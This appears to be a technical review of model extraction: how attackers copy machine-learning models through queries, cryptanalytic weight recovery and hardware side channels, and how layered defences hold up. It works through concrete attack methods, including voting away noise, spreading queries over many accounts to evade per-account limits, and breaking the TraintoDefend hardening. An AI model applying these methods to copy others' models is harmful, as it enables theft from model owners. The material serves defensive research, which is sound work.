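# Layered defences against model extraction: hardened models, restricted outputs and query limits

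## How models are copied and which defences block which route

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model's behaviour, parameters or architecture without its owner's permission. A company that has paid to train a model often keeps it private and sells access to it. Customers either send inputs, called queries, to an online service and get answers back, or buy a device with the model inside. An outsider can use either arrangement to try to copy the model. Researchers call the original the victim and the attacker's copy the surrogate. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes taking the stored model file from a server separately, as direct theft. Ordinary computer security has to deal with that.

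Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers in 2005, but most of the research dates from 2016 onwards, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber show in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers. By 2016, companies such as Amazon and BigML were offering predictions over the internet. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on these two services and then attacked them as an outsider would. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every test input. An attacker might copy a model to avoid paying for each query, to study a spam filter and then evade it, or to learn about the private data used to train the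 model.

### What an attacker may want

Many attackers want only a surrogate with similar abilities. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, which is how often the surrogate's answers are correct, from fidelity, which is how often they match the victim's, mistakes included. Someone building a rival product cares about accuracy and would rather not copy the victim's mistakes. Someone planning to fool the victim cares about fidelity, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original.

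A more ambitious attacker wants the parameters, the weights and biases set during training. The usual standard is functional equivalence, which *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) defines with two tolerances. Models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for an input x from that set. Queries alone cannot distinguish between sets of parameters that produce identical behaviour. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, multiplying the weights and bias going into a neuron by a positive number c and dividing the weights going out of it by c changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour.

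The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the network layers, can also be worth stealing. A thief who learns a new design can train it for another task. Knowing the architecture also helps a thief recover the parameters. In the physical attacks that Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) review in *SoK*, everyone who recovered parameters had either extracted the architecture first or assumed it was known.

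### What an answer gives away

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. Its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. For one photograph, the logits might be 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by their sum, which gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The service can return the logits, the probabilities, or only the word "cat", which is called a hard label.

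The probabilities for the losing classes are useful to an attacker. A dog probability of 0.24 shows that this cat looks rather like a dog, and a surrogate can learn from that. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on altering probabilities to frustrate copying, cites an experiment by Furlanello and colleagues in which destroying the pattern among the losing classes removed most of the benefit of training on another model's outputs. Explanations reveal still more. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, notes that a derivative can reveal local parameters, while a counterfactual (a changed input that would have received a different answer) can show where the boundary between two classes lies.

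An attacker also has a query budget, the number of queries that money, time or the service's rules allow. Oliynyk and colleagues give the example of a service with 1,000 free queries a day, where an attacker with no money can get 3,000 answers in three days.

### Three routes to a copy

In most published attacks, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model, records its answers, and trains a surrogate model to respond in the same way. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes the usual training objective when the service returns probabilities, which is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between victim and surrogate. Developers legitimately use the same technique, distillation, to make small models out of large ones. It becomes extraction when the owner has not agreed,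 as in the 2026 distillation campaigns against commercial language models. The attacker does not need the victim's training data. Some attacks use unrelated inputs, and in the "data-free" attacks that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes, the attacker generates inputs from scratch and refines them using the victim's answers.

Solving for parameters treats each answer as an equation. Logistic regression, the kind of model that Tramèr and colleagues copied on Amazon, shows how. For an input x with d features it returns the probability

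p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

where the d weights in w and the single number β are secret. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The attacker knows x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in w and β, and d + 1 random queries are very likely to determine all d + 1 unknowns. With hard labels, each query reveals only the sign of w·x + β, so the attacker can't solve for the unknowns directly.

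Neural networks take more effort to copy. Most of the networks in this research use ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network therefore behaves like a surface of flat pieces that meet at creases, where neurons switch on or off. Cryptanalytic attacks locate these creases and calculate the weights from the change in slope, one layer at a time.

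Recovering a model's parameters takes far more queries than training a surrogate to imitate it. Oliynyk and colleagues list an attack that trained a surrogate of an image classifier with roughly 21 million parameters. It used 60,000 queries, about one for every 350 parameters, and the surrogate reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with the victim's 78.8%. Carlini and colleagues used about three million queries on a network of 100,000 parameters, about 30 per parameter, and got a far more exact copy. On a free allowance of 1,000 queries a day, the surrogate would take two months and the exact copy about eight years. A quota that makes parameter recovery impractical may therefore only delay an attacker who is satisfied with a good imitation.

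An attacker who can get near the machine can also try to recover a model's weights from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emission, which depend on the numbers it is processing. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used correlation power analysis, which they explain in *Kraken*. The attacker runs the model on known inputs and records the emission each time. Then, for one secret weight, the attacker tries every possible value, works out what the chip would have computed with it, and predicts the power use, often from the number of ones in the binary result. The attacker picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the recordings. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so testing them all takes little compute, and the hard part is getting clean enough recordings.

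This route requires some physical access. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee attaching a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. The *Kraken* experiments also detected leakage from a graphics processor 100 cm away through glass, though the attempt to extract a language model's weights from that distance was only a proof of concept. An attacker who can only run software on the same machine can observe its timing and cache use, but Oliynyk and colleagues report that these two channels reveal only the architecture.

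An attacker can use more than one route. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines physical measurements with solving for the parameters from hard labels. Other researchers have read the architecture from electromagnetic emissions and then trained a surrogate on the model's answers.

### Four kinds of defence

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups defences mainly by purpose: detecting an attack, proving ownership afterwards, or preventing the copy. Grouping defences by what they change makes it easier to see which route each one can block.

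In mathematical hardening, the owner trains, builds or encrypts the model in a way that makes its parameters harder to recover. For example, Chabanne and colleagues added redundant layers to a ReLU network to complicate its structure without changing what it does.

Side-channel countermeasures hide physical leakage. Masking, for example, splits a secret value into random shares so that no single measurement depends on the secret.

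Controlled output release means returning less, coarser or altered information in each answer, as when a service sends hard labels in place of probabilities.

Interaction limits restrict who may query a model and how much. They include quotas, identity checks, charges, bans and screening. For example, a screening system called SEAT blocks a user after too many suspiciously similar queries.

| Route | Mathematical hardening | Side-channel countermeasures | Controlled output release | Interaction limits |
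|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers | Does nothing if the answers stay the same | Does nothing | Raises cost: each answer teaches the surrogate less | Raises cost: fewer answers per account |
| Solving for parameters from chosen queries | Acts here, but adaptive attacks can defeat it | Does nothing | Raises cost: coarser answers call for more queries or better-chosen ones | Raises cost, steeply for large networks |
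| Measuring the hardware | Does nothing: the chip still computes with the weights | Acts here: each measurement reveals less | Does nothing | Does nothing once the attacker holds the device |

No single defence in the table blocks all three routes, which is the main reason to combine them. Masking is useless against a client who trains a copy on the model's answers, because that client takes no measurements, and a query quota is useless against someone who owns the device and can run it all night.

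How much a defence gains by forcing an attacker to make more queries depends on how many the attack already needed. When Tramèr and colleagues used only hard labels, their attacks on some models needed up to 100 times as many queries but still matched the victim on more than 99% of the input space. A hundredfold increase would be a minor obstacle to an attack that needs a few hundred queries, but it would probably make one that needs three million impractical.

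A couple of the "does nothing" cells need qualifying. Some owners retrain a model so that its answers are less useful for training a copy. *ADS-C* counts this as hardening, and it does affect copying by training on answers, but it needs the original data and a new training run. Encryption leaves some routes open. Secure inference, a family of methods that lets a client use a model without either side showing the other its data, leaves the answers readable, and Carlini and colleagues designed their attack to work from those answers. Yoshida and colleagues recovered parameters from a chip's electromagnetic emissions even though the model's data was encrypted.

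Two other well-known techniques are not in the table because neither blocks a route. Watermarking hides a signature in the model so that the owner can recognise a copy after it has been made. Differential privacy, in its usual role, limits what anyone can learn about individual records in the training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) states that differential privacy gives no guarantee against extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

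### Why the attacker must know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it. Researchers therefore test defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. This assumption is strict but fair, because many defences are published and an attacker with a large enough query budget can often work out the others by experiment.

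An attacker can adapt to rounding by putting its inputs further apart. If a service rounds its probabilities, two nearly identical inputs get the same answer, and the attacker cannot measure a slope between them. With enough distance between the inputs, the answers differ by more than the rounding. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how an attack of this sort got past rounding. The same paper breaks TraintoDefend, a hardening method that trains neurons to have similar weights. Until then, this method was the only defence that researchers believed effective against cryptanalytic extraction. The paper's attack on TraintoDefend groups its observations in a way that accounts for the similar weights.

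Zheng and colleagues added random noise to answers near the boundary between classes, but Yan and colleagues got around this by sending each query several times and using the varying answers to estimate the true one. Attackers copying a language model can also alter its answers before training on them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests attackers who paraphrase the answers or translate them into French and back. This may weaken hidden marks that would identify the copy, but it may also remove some of what made the answers worth copying, so the paper measures both effects.

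NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits, query detection and architectures built to resist side channels. This is a reason to assess how much harder each defence makes an attack, rather than to leave the defence out.

Evidence about which defences block which routes comes in several kinds. A proof can set a limit that no attacker can exceed, but only for the models and rules it assumes. An attack experiment is most informative when the attack succeeds, because a failure may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. Physical measurements show how many recordings it takes to recover a weight from a particular chip, but another chip may leak differently. Testing several defences together can reveal interference that separate tests would miss. Reports from deployed services show what real attackers do and on what scale, though a company can count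 only the attacks it notices. Surveys and official guidance gather these results and show where evidence is missing. Oliynyk and colleagues compared known attacks with known defences and found many pairs that nobody had tested. They also suspected that results depend on who runs the test, since inventors of attacks and inventors of defences each put more effort into their own methods.

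## What proofs establish about noise, query counts and combined defences

The most precise proofs about extraction are for linear models, which score an input x as w·x + β, where the d weights in w and the bias β are secret. Companies mostly sell larger networks, but many of these also end in a linear step. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) recount in *HE-OFT* how researchers recovered the last layer of a commercial language model through its public interface for a few tens of dollars.

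### Exact scores and hard labels

As with logistic regression, an attacker who receives exact scores can solve for the d + 1 unknowns, and well-chosen inputs make the algebra simple. The model returns β for an input of all zeros. For an input with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, it returns w_i + β, so subtracting β gives w_i. If a model with two features returns 1 for (0, 0), 4 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), then β is 1 and the weights are 3 and −2.

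*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) shows that d + 1 suitable queries recover the model exactly and with certainty, whatever the secret weights are. With fewer queries, at least one parameter stays undetermined.

Hard labels force the attacker to search. Suppose a model has one feature between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" above some secret threshold. The attacker asks about 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Ten queries narrow the threshold down to an interval of width 1/1,024. An attacker who sent random inputs would need on the order of a thousand queries to do as well.

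With d features, the model is a halfspace, meaning that a flat boundary separates its two labels. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin, so that there is no bias to find. Doubling all the weights changes no label, so only the direction of the weight vector w matters, and the error ε is the distance between the true and estimated w when both have length 1. The best search methods need O(d log(1/ε)) queries, and in experiments that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite, the number was about 2d log(1/ε). Because the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, each tenfold reduction in error takes the same number of extra queries as the one before.

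Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with 64 features. They needed 900 labels to reach an error of 0.0001 (the formula, with natural logarithms, gives about 1,180). With exact scores, they would have needed only 64 queries to recover the same model. Withholding the scores raised the attacker's cost fourteenfold, to nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query.

### Random wrong answers

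A service could also return the wrong label at random, with some probability ρ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this fails against a two-class model if ρ is below one half for every input. Take any search that succeeds without noise, using q queries, with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker runs the same search but sends each query many times and keeps the most frequent answer. The attack then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

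8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries in total. The quantity 1 − 2ρ is the gap between the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones. As the gap closes, the number of repeats grows with its inverse square. The logarithm is there because all q votes have to come out right, and it adds little.

For a search that needs 1,000 queries without noise, with δ = 0.01, the theorem gives these figures:

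| Error probability ρ | Repeats of each query | Total queries | Cost at $0.0001 each | Wrong answers to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 | 144,000 | $14 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.25 | 368 | 368,000 | $37 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.4 | 2,303 | 2.3 million | $230 | 2 in 5 |

Few customers would pay for a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time, yet an attacker can overcome that noise for $37. Customers could also repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this takes many queries. By the same formula, a customer who wants to be 99% certain of a single answer at ρ = 0.25 needs about 147 repeats, compared with the attacker's 368 per query.

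The totals are enough for the attack to work, but they are also not a guaranteed minimum, because a better attack may need fewer queries. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that the chance of a wrong majority among k repeats is at most exp(−k(1 − 2ρ)²/2). By this bound, a quarter as many queries are enough, or about 92,000 at ρ = 0.25 and 576,000 at ρ = 0.4. In practice, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a search method designed for noisy answers to copy the 64-feature digit classifier at ρ = 0.4 in 36,546 queries, about 40 times the noise-free count, for $3.65.

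### Where the noise theorem stops applying

The voting attack works only if the service adds fresh noise each time a query is repeated. A service can prevent this by storing and reusing each answer, or by calculating the noise from the input with a secret key. The same input then always gets the same reply, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, build this consistency into a defence that alters scores. Their stronger variant, ModelGuard-S, groups similar sets of scores and returns one representative for each group. It always returns the oldest representative that is close enough, because the nearest one could change as the list of representatives grew. They tested a version that returned the nearest one by sending 50,000 images twice to a classifier with 256 classes. On the second pass 2,335 answers changed, and averaging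 the two passes cut the attacker's error on those answers from 0.300 to 0.193.

Consistency stops only exact repeats, though. An attacker can send several slightly cropped or flipped versions of an image and average the answers, an attack that Tang and colleagues test. For linear models, the attacker can instead draw random inputs, multiply each by its label (+1 or −1) and add up the results. The parts of the inputs perpendicular to w cancel out, so the sum points along w. On average, wrong labels scale the sum by 1 − 2ρ without changing its direction. Storing answers doesn't prevent this attack if the noise on different inputs is independent.

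The theorem also requires ρ to stay below one half everywhere, and a defender can break that condition by concentrating the wrong answers near the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence of this kind by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which draws a slightly different linear model for each query. These models agree on inputs far from the boundary, so most customers notice nothing, but near it the answers are almost random. The efficient search methods failed because they send most of their queries there.

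Averaging over random inputs still worked. It took up to 10,000 queries (roughly $1) to reach an error of 0.1 and about 10 million (roughly $1,000) to reach 0.001. With this defence, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², so a tenfold gain in precision takes about a hundred times as many. But the defence would hardly hinder an attacker who only wants a rough copy.

With more than two classes, noise is a weaker defence than the theorem suggests. Suppose a ten-class service is wrong 60% of the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other nine classes. The right label then appears 40% of the time and each wrong label about 7%, so a vote still finds the right one.

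In *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) construct noise that an attacker cannot average away. The service answers with a fair coin toss whenever an input falls in a chosen region, which receives a fraction 2ε of all queries. The construction assumes that some decoy model agrees with the true model outside this region and contradicts it everywhere inside. Both models then fit the service's answers equally well, so an attacker who looks for the best fit cannot tell them apart with any number of queries.

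When ε = 0.05, the service tosses a coin on 10% of queries and gives honest users a wrong answer 5% of the time. An attacker who has to guess between the true model and the decoy gets a copy that disagrees with the original on 5% of inputs, on average. The copy is therefore about as accurate as the service itself.

This limit depends on the decoy and on the coin being fair. For a linear model, the region cannot be a strip along both sides of the boundary, because no other linear model reverses every label in the strip and keeps all the rest. As a practical example, Xian and colleagues use the boundary noise of Zheng and colleagues, with settings that flip 48% of labels near the boundary. If repeated queries drew fresh noise, the remaining bias would let the voting attack succeed with about 58,000 repeats per query for the 1,000-query search above.

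### Limits on recovering altered scores

Tang and colleagues take a different approach and ask how well anyone could undo the changes that a defence makes to its scores. Let Y be the true scores for N queries over C classes, Ŷ the scores that the service releases, and Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction of Y by any method at all. They prove that

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y|Ŷ) / NC)

where the left side is the expected total squared error and h(Y|Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the true scores remain to someone who has seen the released ones. ModelGuard-S tries to keep this uncertainty as large as it can while leaving the top class unchanged and limiting the total change to each set of scores.

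Suppose a released score narrows the true one to an interval of width 0.1, with all values in it equally likely and each score independent of the others. The entropy per score is then ln 0.1, so the mean squared error is at least 0.1²/(2πe), or about 0.0006, however much computing power the attacker has. That corresponds to a typical error of at least 0.024. The best possible guess, the middle of the interval, has a typical error of 0.029, so the bound is fairly tight here.

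The bound applies to the scores, but the owner wants to protect the model. Tang and colleagues connect the two with a second result. If the loss function is smooth enough and the surrogate has the victim's architecture, a large error in the scores implies a large distance between the two models' parameters. They acknowledge that neural networks may not meet the smoothness condition. Even where the result holds, it sets no minimum on how often the surrogate gives a wrong label. ModelGuard always keeps the top class correct, so an attacker can ignore the scores and train on hard labels. Tang and colleagues concede that hard labels alone were enough to make a good copy on a ten-class image task.

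The bound also drops to zero if the attacker can work out even one score exactly, because the joint entropy is then minus infinity. This always happens when the formula includes all C classes, since the scores sum to one and the last follows from the others. Leaving out one class fixes this. ModelGuard-S poses a harder problem because it returns the first answer in each new group unaltered. If the list of representatives starts empty and only one client uses the service, that client can recognise these answers because their values have not appeared before. The bound is then informative only about the remaining answers, and for a linear model each unaltered answer gives the attacker an exact equation.

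The entropy also depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who starts with a decent surrogate can predict many of the scores before querying, and the owner can't measure how many. Finally, the proof assumes the attacker learns only from queries, so it gives no assurance against physical measurement.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, try to limit the number of honest answers instead. Their defence tracks how much of each class a client's queries have covered and starts falsifying scores once the coverage passes a threshold. To set the threshold, they cap the number of honest answers in the sensitive part of each class at

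ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is an error rate for the copy and δ a probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the cap is 184 answers.

An attacker who stays within this cap can still make a good copy. Chen and colleagues derive the cap from Hoeffding's inequality, which they use to bound how far the copy's error on the queries can differ from its error on new inputs. With few answers the bound is loose, so the attacker cannot be sure that the copy is good. Yet the cap allows 184 answers, and 65 exact scores are enough to recover a linear model with 64 weights and a bias perfectly. Chen and colleagues also restate ModelGuard's bound for their own defence, QUEEN, but that bound cannot protect the answers that QUEEN returns unaltered.

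### Combining defences in an attack tree

These results mostly treat one defence at a time. An attack tree is a simple way to reason about several. The attacker's goal, a usable copy of the model, sits at the top. The alternative attack routes branch from it, and each route branches into the steps it requires. The attacker has to complete every step on a route, so the effort for that route is the sum of the effort for its steps. The attacker needs only one route and will take the easiest, so the effort needed to get a copy is the smallest of the route totals.

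The effects of defences on the same route can multiply. If one defence raises the number of queries an attack needs tenfold and another raises it fivefold, together they may raise it fiftyfold. For the 64-feature digit classifier, hiding the scores raised the count from 64 to 900, and adding noise at ρ = 0.4 raised it to 36,546, about 570 times the original figure. An allowance of 1,000 queries a day would stretch the attack to 37 days, though the queries would still cost only $3.65.

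Multiplying the factors is valid only if each defence keeps its full effect when the other is present, which is often not the case. For example, rounding scores increases the number of queries some attacks need, but if the service already returns only hard labels, there are no scores to round, and the extra factor is 1.

Defences against different extraction routes do not multiply each other's protection. Suppose a company sells a model both online, at one cent per query, and inside a device. Training a surrogate takes 60,000 queries and $400 of computing. Solving for the parameters takes three million queries and $2,000 of analysis. Measuring the device costs $8,000 for equipment and laboratory time. The prices are invented, but the query counts match attacks described earlier.

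| Route | Original cost | After hardening the parameters | After also making answers less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers | $1,000 | $1,000 | $12,400 |
| Solving for parameters | $32,000 | $3,002,000 | $3,002,000 |
| Measuring the hardware | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| **Cheapest** | **$1,000** | **$1,000** | **$8,000** |

The company first hardens the model so that solving for its parameters takes a hundred times as many queries. This makes that route almost $3 million more expensive, but the attacker's cost doesn't change because training a surrogate is cheaper. The company then alters its answers so that training a surrogate takes twenty times as many queries. The attacker's cost rises only eightfold, to $8,000, because measuring the device is now the cheapest route. Altering the answers further won't raise that cost until the company protects the hardware.

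Different routes can produce different kinds of copy, so the attack tree has to reflect which kind the attacker wants. An attacker who needs the exact parameters cannot use a surrogate, which rules out that route. Hardening still adds no protection here, because measuring the device already took less effort than solving for the parameters. If the company sold the model only as an online service, hardening would be the defence that mattered against this attacker.

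Kanpak and colleagues prove that a route of this kind that needs few queries exists in a system that serves an encrypted classifier. Clients receive only hard labels, up to a fixed allowance, and copying the final network layer with 90% fidelity takes three to five queries per parameter. A dishonest server can avoid those queries by giving the clients part of the encrypted layer to decrypt together in place of an answer. With four classes, a single request can expose the whole layer. The clients cannot refuse only these requests, because the encryption hides the contents from them as well as from the server. Closing this route requires a way to check what the server computed, and a smaller query allowance would not help.

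Several defences can fail together if they share a weakness. Suppose a service flips a quarter of its labels, drawing the noise separately for each account. It stores the answers it gives each account and limits each account to 1,000 queries a day. An attacker with one account cannot remove the noise by repeating a query and taking the majority answer, because the service returns the same answer each time. But if accounts are cheap, the attacker can open 368 of them and send each of the search's 1,000 queries once from every account. This provides the 368 fresh answers per query that the theorem requires, within one day and without any account exceeding its limit.

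The same applies to estimates of how likely a combination is to fail. If two defences each fail independently one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. But if both rely on the same identity check, and it fails one time in ten, both fail at least one time in ten. Kanpak and colleagues account for pooling in their proof. When decryption takes t clients and each may ask Q queries, they assume that t − 1 dishonest clients share (t − 1)Q answers. With t = 10 and Q = 1,000, the query limit that matters is 9,000.

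## Attack experiments on mathematically hardened models

Most proofs about extraction cover linear models. For neural networks, nearly all the evidence on mathematical hardening comes from researchers who attack a hardened model and report what they recover. They usually start from the same five-step attack, and most hardening methods are meant to break one of its steps.

### How an attacker solves for the weights

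Carlini and colleagues published this attack in 2020. It relies on critical points, which are inputs where the slope of a ReLU network's output changes abruptly because a single neuron switches on or off.

The attacker first looks for critical points along a straight line through the space of inputs. If the output has different slopes at two places on the line, there is a critical point between them. When only one neuron switches in that interval, the attacker can find the critical point by extending the two straight segments and calculating where they meet.

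Next, the attacker measures the slope on both sides of the crease and subtracts one from the other. Every neuron that did not switch contributes the same amount to both slopes, so its contribution cancels. Suppose the neuron that switched has weights 2 and 6 on its two inputs, and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit the neuron produces. Crossing the crease then changes the slope by 1 along the first input and by 3 along the second. The attacker doesn't know the factor of 0.5 but can see that the second weight is three times the first. These relative weights, with a bias on the same scale, are the neuron's signature.

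The third step is to work out which observations belong to which neuron. A line crosses the creases of many neurons in several layers, and the crossings are unlabelled, so the attacker groups observations with matching signatures. In deeper layers, grouping also recovers missing weights. On average, half the neurons in the previous layer are off at any critical point, which hides the weights on their connections, but other critical points of the same neuron reveal those weights.

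The attacker must then find each neuron's sign. Weights of 2 and 6 give the same ratio as −2 and −6, but the two neurons are active on opposite sides of the crease. *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains that the next layer can absorb a positive scaling factor but not a negative one. In 2020, the general method tried every combination of signs in a layer, so each extra neuron doubled the work. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) describes how later attackers removed this bottleneck and recovered signs in networks with up to eight layers.

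Once the attacker knows one layer completely, they can use that layer's outputs as known inputs to the next and repeat the process, but errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct binary digits.

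The attack needed about 370,000 queries (2^18.5) for a network with 4,020 parameters and about three million (2^21.5) for a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters. Copying the classifier took less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. These results assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives exact outputs calculated with 64-bit precision.

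### Attacks that need only the label

Carlini and colleagues did not test defences, but they thought detecting the attack, adding noise or returning only hard labels would each "easily break" it. This was a fair judgement of their own attack, but others soon found ways to extract models from hard labels alone.

An attacker who sees only hard labels can't measure a slope, but can search along a line for the point where the label changes. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces and bends where it meets a neuron's crease. These bends replace the critical points used in the original attack. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, used this approach to recover parameters in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially.

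Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found an exception in neurons that are on for almost every input, so an attacker rarely sees them switch. One such neuron can stop the attack, and leaving it out makes the copy noticeably wrong. Finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

Attacks have improved since then. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the grouping step by several orders of magnitude and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for reading digits. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), by Ito and colleagues, introduces a more efficient method for recovering the signs.

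A copy that gives the same labels as the victim may still have the wrong parameters. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined parameter recovery with training on labels, and gave their simulated attacker privileged access to the victim's internal values. When they stopped the sign search from using the victim's weights, it got more of the signs wrong, but the finished copy's predictions still agreed closely with the victim's. That copy would be just as harmful to an owner worried about imitation, but its agreement on labels overstates how accurately the attacker has recovered the parameters.

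### TraintoDefend makes neurons alike

Kurian and Aysu designed TraintoDefend, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, to exploit the attack's reliance on differences between neurons. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + λ · Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

Here L_task is the ordinary training error, w_i and w_j are the weights of two neurons in the same layer, and the sum runs over the chosen pairs. A larger λ makes the neurons more alike but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The finished network has the same size and speed as before.

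Kurian and Aysu reasoned that neurons with similar weights would switch together, so that no measurement could isolate one of them. For example, the neuron above has weights 2 and 6 and a factor of 0.5, and a second neuron might have weights 2 and 4 and a factor of 1. If both switch during one measurement, the slopes change by 3 and 7. The ratio of these changes is about 2.3, but the correct ratios are 3 for the first neuron and 2 for the second.

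However, the neurons must be similar but not identical. If the second neuron also had weights 2 and 6, the slopes would change by 3 and 9, which is the correct ratio. The attacker could replace both neurons with one and lose nothing. Kurian and Aysu use identical neurons as their worked example and conclude that the attacker gets a false signature, but their formula gives the true one.

They argue that protecting the first layer is enough, because an attacker who gets that layer wrong will use wrong values to calculate the second, and the errors will grow from there. Restricting the penalty to the first layer, or to a random share of the neuron pairs in it, also makes it easier to keep the network accurate during training.

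Kurian and Aysu tested 13 small networks, seven trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and six on random data. The existing attack took between 14 minutes and four hours to extract the unprotected versions. It had not extracted any of the protected versions when they stopped it after 48 hours. Protection changed the accuracy of the MNIST networks by −0.92 to +0.83 percentage points.

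The accuracy figures are hard to generalise because the unprotected networks were only 70% to 91% accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, trained a small network to 97.7% accuracy on the same digits. A network that accurate may depend more on the differences between its neurons, and so may lose more accuracy when training suppresses those differences.

The 48-hour time limit is also weak evidence, because it is only 12 times as long as the longest successful attack, and a program that makes no progress may have a fixable fault. To supplement it, Kurian and Aysu took the least similar pair of neurons in one network and estimated the chance that a random input would switch on one neuron but not the other. The penalty cut this chance from 0.74 to 0.0017. That is still about one input in 590, and the attack on the unprotected version of this network used more than five million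 queries. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence does not improve theoretical security.

In a press release from their university (NC State, 2025), Kurian said, "We know this mechanism works." Aysu expected attackers to eventually find a way around any security measure, and they found a way around this one in a year.

### Why SimBreak recovered the weights

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, from November 2026, introduces the SimBreak attack. The paper first looks for the stage at which the old attack had failed. If Kurian and Aysu were right, measurements near a critical point should often have crossed two creases at once. The tests covered about 1.6 million measurements at each of five step sizes, on six protected MNIST networks. At the three smallest step sizes, no measurement crossed more than one crease in the first layer.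 At a step size of 0.0001 there were 15 double crossings, all in one network. Only at 0.001 did they appear in every network, where they made up at most 3.4% of the measurements.

Two neurons with similar weights can switch at different inputs. A small enough step around a critical point crosses only one neuron's crease, unless the point lies on both. The measurements were therefore clean and contained the weights that the defence was supposed to hide.

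The old attack failed at the grouping step. It compared two observations weight by weight and matched them if about ten of the 784 weights agreed. This rule is safe in an ordinary network because different neurons almost never have ten matching weights, but in a protected network they often do. Matches also form chains, so one false match between two neurons merges all their observations.

In unprotected networks with 8 to 64 neurons per layer, the old rule made no false matches. In the protected versions it made between 83 and 50,074, and every neuron in the first layer ended up in a mixed group. The program keeps collecting critical points until it has as many groups as neurons. With the groups merged, it could never reach that number, which would explain why it ran for 48 hours without a result.

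SimBreak changes only the attack's matching rule. To compare two observations, it finds the single scaling factor that best fits one to the other across all the weights that both contain, then measures the remaining mismatch, so a few matching weights can no longer outweigh hundreds that differ. It also compares the biases, using the same scaling factor, to separate neurons whose creases are parallel. The new rule raised recovery of first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% in all six networks. The largest relative error was about two parts in ten million, and the attack needed only about 27 to 200 critical points per network.

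TraintoDefend made the differences between neurons smaller, but exact outputs let the attacker measure very small differences. To hide the weights, the defence would have to shrink those differences below the precision of the measurements, and it is unclear how much accuracy the network would then lose.

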